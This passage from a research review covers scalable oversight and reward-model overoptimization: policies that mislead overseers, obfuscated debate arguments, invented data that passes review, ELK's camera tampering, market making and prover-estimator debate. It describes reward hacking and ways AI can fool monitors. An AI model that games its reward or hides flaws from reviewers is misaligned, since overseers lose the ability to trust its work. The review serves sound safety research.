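The researchers also ran a stress test in which the policy earned extra reward for misleading the overseer. Without the second model, the average fell to 1.73 good words while the negligent overseer's score stayed at 4.00. With the second model, the average was 2.87 good words. Before relying on quick judgments, a developer could run a similar test by training a spare copy of the policy to raise P on tasks whose verdicts are already known.

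In the main run, recalibration provides some protection, since the predictor learns to give quick judgments less weight when they stop matching verdicts. It would be safer to collect quick judgments about something the policy can't easily shape, such as whether two figures from the report match the raw data.

### Predictors that share the policy's blind spots

A predictor built from the same model as the policy might overrate the mistakes that the policy tends to make. Wang, Du and colleagues found that predictors score their own family's answers about 0.1 standard deviations higher. But policies trained against a related predictor didn't gain a larger share of unsupported reward than those trained against an unrelated one (estimated difference 0.2 percentage points, interval −10 to 10). A bonus that is the same for every answer also has no effect on the update.

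This doesn't rule out shared blind spots, because every predictor in the study had trained on answers from all three families. The researchers suggest that a predictor learns to recognize a model's faults by training on that model's outputs. If so, the remedy would be to audit the policy's own outputs, whatever model the predictor comes from.

Training the predictor on more data helped much more than using a different model family. When the researchers chose the best of 64 answers, the unsupported share of the gain was 42% with predictors trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Changing the family mostly changed how the policies went wrong, since neither predictor could check facts. For the technical reports, giving the predictor a search tool or the raw data files would probably help more than changing its underlying model.

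### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

A common defense is to use several predictors, called an ensemble, and take their average or lowest score. An output that exploits an error in one predictor should score badly with the others. The evidence for ensembles has become more mixed since *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

Wolf and colleagues combined the predictors from successive rounds by taking their average or lowest score. With small predictors, the average did no better than the latest predictor alone. With predictors about twice as large, both the average and the lowest score came close to the best method by the fourth round. The best method was to train one predictor on all the comparisons, which requires only one model during training.

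Wang, Du and colleagues used the lower of two scores from different model families. This cut the unsupported share of the gain from 41% to 22%, and the verdicts were slightly higher than without an ensemble. But the judges preferred the trained policy's answers only 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% without the ensemble, and the average answer grew from 424 to 728 tokens. Whether the ensemble helped therefore depends on whether the verdicts or the judges are right, and there were only two runs. A penalty on long answers did worse on every measure, with a quality of 60.4%. It shortened the answers but did not make the predictor better at recognizing good ones.

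A related defense lowers the reward where the predictor is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues mention a supporting theoretical result: a policy trained on the best-fitting reward estimate can fail where one trained on a deliberately cautious estimate succeeds, as long as the data cover the right outputs. Confident mistakes are harder to handle because the penalty applies only where the predictor is uncertain.

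Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, checked for overrated scores when training robots. One model generated a video of what each possible action would lead to, and another scored the video. A third model had learned from real executions which high scores tend to be wrong. The program replaced an existing training example only if the new one scored clearly higher and the third model rated that score as reliable. Robots trained on the result succeeded in 76.25% of attempts, 3.00 percentage points more than with the original examples, and the check for overrated scores accounted for 1.47 points of the gain. The candidate actions were fixed in advance, however. A policy trained with reinforcement learning would keep producing new ones and could learn to exploit the third model too.

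### Limits on drift and early stopping

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting version. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this acted like stopping training early. The penalty kept the policy closer to its starting version but did not improve the true score at any given distance from it. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

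The limit can still prevent a collapse. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the flat verdicts in their runs to a penalty that imposes such a limit. When they weakened the penalty in an exploratory run, the verdict fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties.

How much drift to allow depends on how much the predictor has learned. Aouad and colleagues derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as

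√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Allowing more drift than log M supports adds risk without adding quality. The formula also implies slow returns to labeling. Going from 200 comparisons to 40,000 doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best real gain closely followed the square root of log M. These tests selected or reweighted existing answers, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning follows the same curve, and a verdict from a 20-hour review contains more information than one comparison.

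Early stopping works well if the developer can tell when quality has peaked, but they can't tell from P, which keeps rising after the peak. Ye and Benton used 100 fresh expert grades for each check. At 20 hours per report, one check would take 2,000 hours, half of the budget in the running example. Growing disagreement between two predictors is another warning sign, which Wang, Du and colleagues saw in their targeted audits. Measuring it takes no expert time, but it wouldn't reveal an error that both predictors share.

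## Flaws that a quick prediction cannot see

Recalibration can correct a predictor that overrates a certain style or length, because audits supply examples to learn from. It helps much less when a model can't work out anything in seconds that distinguishes a sound report from a flawed one. The text may contain everything a reviewer needs to find the flaw, but finding it still takes days or weeks.

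Factoring is an extreme example of a question that can't be answered quickly even when all the necessary information is available. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. Its digits determine the last digit of the smaller prime, which must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, but anyone who has to answer in a few seconds can do no better than give each option about 25%. Similarly, the best quick prediction of whether an output has a well-hidden flaw is the rate at which outputs of that kind fail.

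### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found such flaws while testing debate, a method in which two debaters defend different answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. People played all the roles, and the questions were about physics. A debater with the wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent couldn't locate. The researchers had fixed several other problems, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but had no fix for this one.

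Their simplest example is a debate over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a standard test that shows a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably identify the false one could also factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest debater's proof contains an error without saying where.

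A similar trick works for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can defend each assertion the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and only one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

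Many correct arguments are long and need every step to hold, so a judge who distrusted all such arguments would reject them too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments for their physics questions. One already had about 30 steps with less than half of it expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it fails only when many steps are wrong.

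The extended review can also miss the flaw in an obfuscated argument. A reviewer might spend 20 hours looking for the faulty step, not find it and pass the report, making the verdict itself wrong. A reviewer who can check the conclusion independently, as with the test for RSA-2048, can fail the report without finding the faulty step.

### Long reports and short ones

The damage can occur even if the policy never hides flaws on purpose. Suppose that at the start of training, long reports pass 90% of extended reviews and short, easily checked ones pass 85%, and the predictor has learned both rates. If the policy writes two reports of each length for a task, the baseline is 0.875, so the long reports score 0.025 above it and the short ones 0.025 below. The difference is small, but it favors long reports at every step, so the policy gradually switches to them.

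Suppose that a long report has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right. Careful work gets one step in 10,000 wrong, so a careful report passes with a probability of 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 90%. If the policy carelessly skips its own checks, it gets 12 steps in 10,000 wrong, and its report passes only 30% of the time. The two kinds of report look almost the same to a reader who checks 50 random steps, because that reader would find an error in 0.5% of the careful reports and 6% of the careless ones.

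The predictor gives both careful and careless long reports 0.9, so the reward doesn't encourage the policy to keep doing the checks. Skipping them is easier and leaves more of the policy's limited computation for other things. Once five in six long reports are careless, 40% of all long reports pass the review.

| Stage | Long reports that pass | P for long reports | P for short reports | Length that training favors |
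|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 90% | 0.9 | 0.85 | Long |
| After the policy drops its checks | 40% | 0.9 | 0.85 | Long |
| After recalibration | 40% | 0.4 | 0.85 | Short |

Audit results quickly correct the predictor's average. If 18 of 20 audited reports are long, about seven of those 18 will pass, where the predictor expected 16. But recalibration then lowers P to 0.4 for every long report, including the careful ones, which still pass 90% of the time. Careful and careless long reports therefore still get the same reward as each other.

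Training now moves the policy back to short reports, which is reasonable if short reports can do the job. If a task needs a long report, every attempt gets 0.4, so the reward minus the baseline is zero and the policy learns nothing about being careful.

If the verdicts were added to the reward with the 1/q correction, careful reports would receive 0.9 on average and careless ones 0.3, even though the predictor can't tell them apart. With an audit probability of 1%, this difference would stand out from the noise after about 600 reports of each kind, of which about six would be audited. The corrected reward has this advantage, but it also has the very high variance that made Li and colleagues' models less accurate.

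### Signs that go with failure

A predictor can be useful without finding the faulty step if it detects some sign that is more common in reports that fail. Suppose that 80% of careless reports omit a cross-check of their totals, compared with 10% of careful ones. The predictor would learn to give about 0.31 to long reports without the cross-check and 0.58 to those with it. Careful reports would then average 0.56 and careless ones 0.37. This gap is about a third of the real difference in pass rates, but it is enough for training to favor careful reports, at least until the policy learns to add the cross-check and still skip the rest of the careful work.

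Some signs of a flaw come from the model that wrote the text. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, and low probabilities may indicate weak reasoning. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debates between models with different roles, with another model's ratings of the reasoning as the standard. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of strong from weak reasoning, the probabilities scored 0.804 for one role but only 0.634 for the other, called the Auditor. A developer would therefore have to test this sign separately on each kind of output.

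Other signs of a flaw may be in the predictor itself. *eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with nlas* (2026) describes experiments on models that monitor AI agents for cheating. The researchers used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into readable text. On some datasets, this text revealed cheating better than the monitor's stated verdicts did. The monitor's written reasoning was even more useful, which suggests that a developer should let the predictor reason before it gives a number.

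A model's internals can contain information that its output leaves out. Cywiński and Ryd (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without revealing it, then recovered the word from the model's internal activity. The word was there because the researchers had trained the model on it, but a policy that writes an obfuscated argument may contain no information about where the error is, just as the dishonest debater doesn't know which side of X the factors are on. The policy's internals might still show that it skipped its checks or that the conclusion is probably false, and a predictor could use either.

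### When the reviewers are wrong

A perfect predictor of verdicts also reproduces the reviewers' mistakes, because squared error penalizes it for lowering a report's score over flaws that they miss. Suppose the policy invents a table of measurements and writes data files that match it. The reviewers compare the two, find no discrepancy and pass 95% of such reports. A predictor that gives these reports 0.95 has an average squared error of about 0.05, while one that gives them 0, a better estimate of their quality, has an average error of 0.95.

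Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied a similar problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looked fine regardless of what happened. To predict that footage, the model may need an internal representation of the tampering, but the footage doesn't show it.

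A natural remedy is to train a second model, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from the predictor's internal state. People supply the answers for training, so they can label correctly only the cases they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those labels:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation of events into terms that people understand.
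- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as the answer.

The two reporters give different answers only when the footage misleads people, which is when a correct answer matters most. The Alignment Research Center, where the three researchers developed the problem, offered prizes for solutions. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains the worry that simply searching for any reporter that fits the data will produce a human simulator. One idea was to reward answers that vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same. But a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

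A developer who trains a model to predict verdicts is deliberately training a human simulator, because the labels are the reviewers' conclusions. This is much less harmful with an extended review than with quick judgments, because far fewer reports can mislead an expert for 20 hours than for one minute. The AI assistants described earlier might reduce the remaining errors.

Researchers haven't solved the underlying problem. Friedl (2026) defines it precisely using causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how variables affect one another and what an agent is trying to achieve.

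### Market making

Arguments can bring hidden flaws to a reviewer's attention. Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes training a model, M, to predict what a person will conclude about a question after hearing the relevant arguments. A second model, Adv, supplies them. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is:

1. M predicts the probability that the person will end up answering yes.
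2. Adv writes an argument meant to move M's prediction as far as possible.
3. M predicts again with that argument in view. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prediction stops changing.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final estimate.

Training brings each of M's predictions closer to the final estimate and rewards Adv at each step for how far the prediction moved. Suppose M first predicts 0.8 for a report, and Adv then points out that a cited source doesn't contain the result. M's prediction falls to 0.2, and the person agrees. After enough similar cases, M should predict 0.2 for such reports from the start. The developer then keeps M and discards Adv.

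The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share pays $1 if the answer is yes and costs $0.50. A trader with an argument that would raise the probability to 0.9 can buy two shares for $1, which will then be worth $1.80 on average. If the price is stable, no available argument would change it much, so the price is an estimate of where opinion will settle.

Adv's reward depends on M's predictions, much as the policy's reward depends on P in the audit scheme. A developer could therefore ask people for final estimates on only a sample of questions. The arguments would replace part of the 20-hour review.

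Like a policy trained with MONA, Adv must consider only the reward for the current step. Otherwise it could release information in small pieces to collect many rewards. Hubinger saw this requirement as an advantage over debate, since checking that a model doesn't plan over several steps should be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

Readers of the proposal raised several objections:

- The procedure finds what convinces the person, which may not be correct. Hubinger agreed that false arguments could be more persuasive than true ones, even after the person has heard every counterargument.
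- Debate might handle longer arguments. To establish the sum of 1,000 numbers, a debate can split the list in half about ten times and check one small addition at the end, while a person who trusts nobody would need to see about 1,000 additions. Hubinger replied that arguments could cite M's own predictions for smaller sums. The critic answered that M's predictions might then support each other in a circle, for example if 8 − 5 = 2 rests on 2 + 5 = 8 and the reverse.
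- Training might never settle, since Adv could keep finding new arguments that make M's latest prediction wrong.
- M may face questions that take people much longer to settle than any in its training data. One reader compared this to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Hubinger said that M's behavior there would depend on facts about neural networks that nobody knew.

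The last objection also applies to a predictor of extended reviews. Verdicts from 20-hour reviews don't teach it what a two-year investigation would find.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried the argument loop without training. The same language model played both roles, and no person took part. The loop ended after ten judgments, or sooner if the last three were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers compared the final answer with the first on five sets of questions with known answers.

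Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen3 models and changed by −1 to +5 points for the GPT and Llama models. Most of the largest Llama gain came from one model, which improved by 17 points on a test of common misconceptions. So a round of objections can improve a model's answers, but these results don't show whether M would learn to predict a person's later conclusion. The researchers also didn't test what happens when a trader uses deceptive arguments.

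### Prover-estimator debate

A direct answer to obfuscated arguments is to require the debater to write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proves that a person then needs to judge only a small, fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. Its motivating example is a legal contract, which would be far too much work to read in full for every training label. But the debater still has to write the full argument, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a version people can check may be much too long to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

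Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the argument short by exploring only one path through it. A model called the prover defends an answer, and a model called the estimator gives probabilities:

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for it.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims that together support it.
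3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If it gave the original claim 0.9 but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.6, a prover that had said "too high" earns 0.3 times the stake for that round. A prover that had said "too low" loses the same amount.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with a higher stake. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

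The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. It only has to give probabilities that the prover can't improve on, which it can do without finding the flaw. Suppose a prover claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two different primes. Exactly one of those primes is below the number's square root. The prover splits that range into four parts that are equally likely to contain it, and claims that each part has no factor. The estimator gives each of these claims a 75% chance and adds that exactly one must be false, so the original claim still gets 0. Unless the prover can factor the number, it can't tell which of the four claims is false, so it gains nothing on average.

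A quick predictor's weakness is that it knows only the failure rate, but here that is enough to stop a bad argument from winning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this with computation comparable to the prover's, although the bound on that computation grows quickly with the number of subclaims per round. Its main factor is 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims, which comes to 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

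### The stability condition

The protocol must also let a correct prover win. An estimator might deny a true claim by slightly lowering its probability for every subclaim. If these small errors add up to a large change in the conclusion, the prover has no large error to point out. The proof therefore requires a ρ-stable argument, meaning that whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

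Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Reversing a quarter of the supporting studies would leave only half of all studies in support. The claim can therefore fail every time even if each supporting study has only a 25% chance of reversal, so ρ is 4. If the claim instead requires ten subclaims to all be true, it can fail every time even if each subclaim has only a 10% chance of being the single false one, so ρ is 10.

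Stability also determines how many debates training needs. The number needed before a wrong answer produces a useful difference in reward grows roughly as ρ<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is on the order of 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. In the second case, the argument has 100,000 final steps, so the protocol takes no less work than checking them all.

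When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones. The outcome for the long reports would be the same as after recalibration, because a careful report whose 1,000 steps must all hold is as unstable as a careless one. The policy would do better to support its conclusions with several independent calculations, so that one mistake doesn't decide the result.

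The paper's first version defined stability with conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. A revision dated July 2026 acknowledges the error. Three new authors corrected it by instead limiting each subclaim's overall probability of error, as in the definition above.

Discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary of the earlier version, raised more basic doubts. Beth Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes wrote that a judge could already avoid being fooled by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty was always telling correct long arguments from obfuscated ones. The protocol doesn't save the correct arguments in the original examples from rejection. Barnes still saw hope if people rarely need such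 arguments, or if a better protocol could recognize when the debaters would be able to find any flaw that existed.

Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that stable arguments exist when a claim has enough independent evidence. They left open how often real questions have such evidence and whether a judge can tell that three pieces of evidence are independent.

Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the proof assumes two similar models with the same methods available, and that a stronger prover could win with arguments the estimator can't defend against. Charlie Steiner asked about systematic human bias, such as people always rating claims with a negative tone as improbable. The prover could choose subclaims that exploit the bias, and the estimator would have to contradict either the person or itself. Irving agreed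 that such errors could break the method. Human error limits this protocol much as errors in the extended review limit a predictor.

### A test with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on multiple-choice questions about long texts. Both started as the same small model, with 1 billion parameters in the main runs and 3 or 8 billion in others. Larger models, rather than people, judged the final claims by majority vote. The estimator learned at every iteration from the squared error of its probabilities, and the prover learned every fifth iteration from its debates.

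The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its starting version. In an example from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can learn, and argue that scale isn't the only problem. Their evidence against scale as the full explanation is weak, since they also list small models, short debates and noisy judgments among the likely causes. They don't think the results refute the protocol, and they recommend first training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable. They didn't build hidden flaws into the debates, so the experiment didn't test the protocol on the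 obfuscated arguments it was designed to handle.
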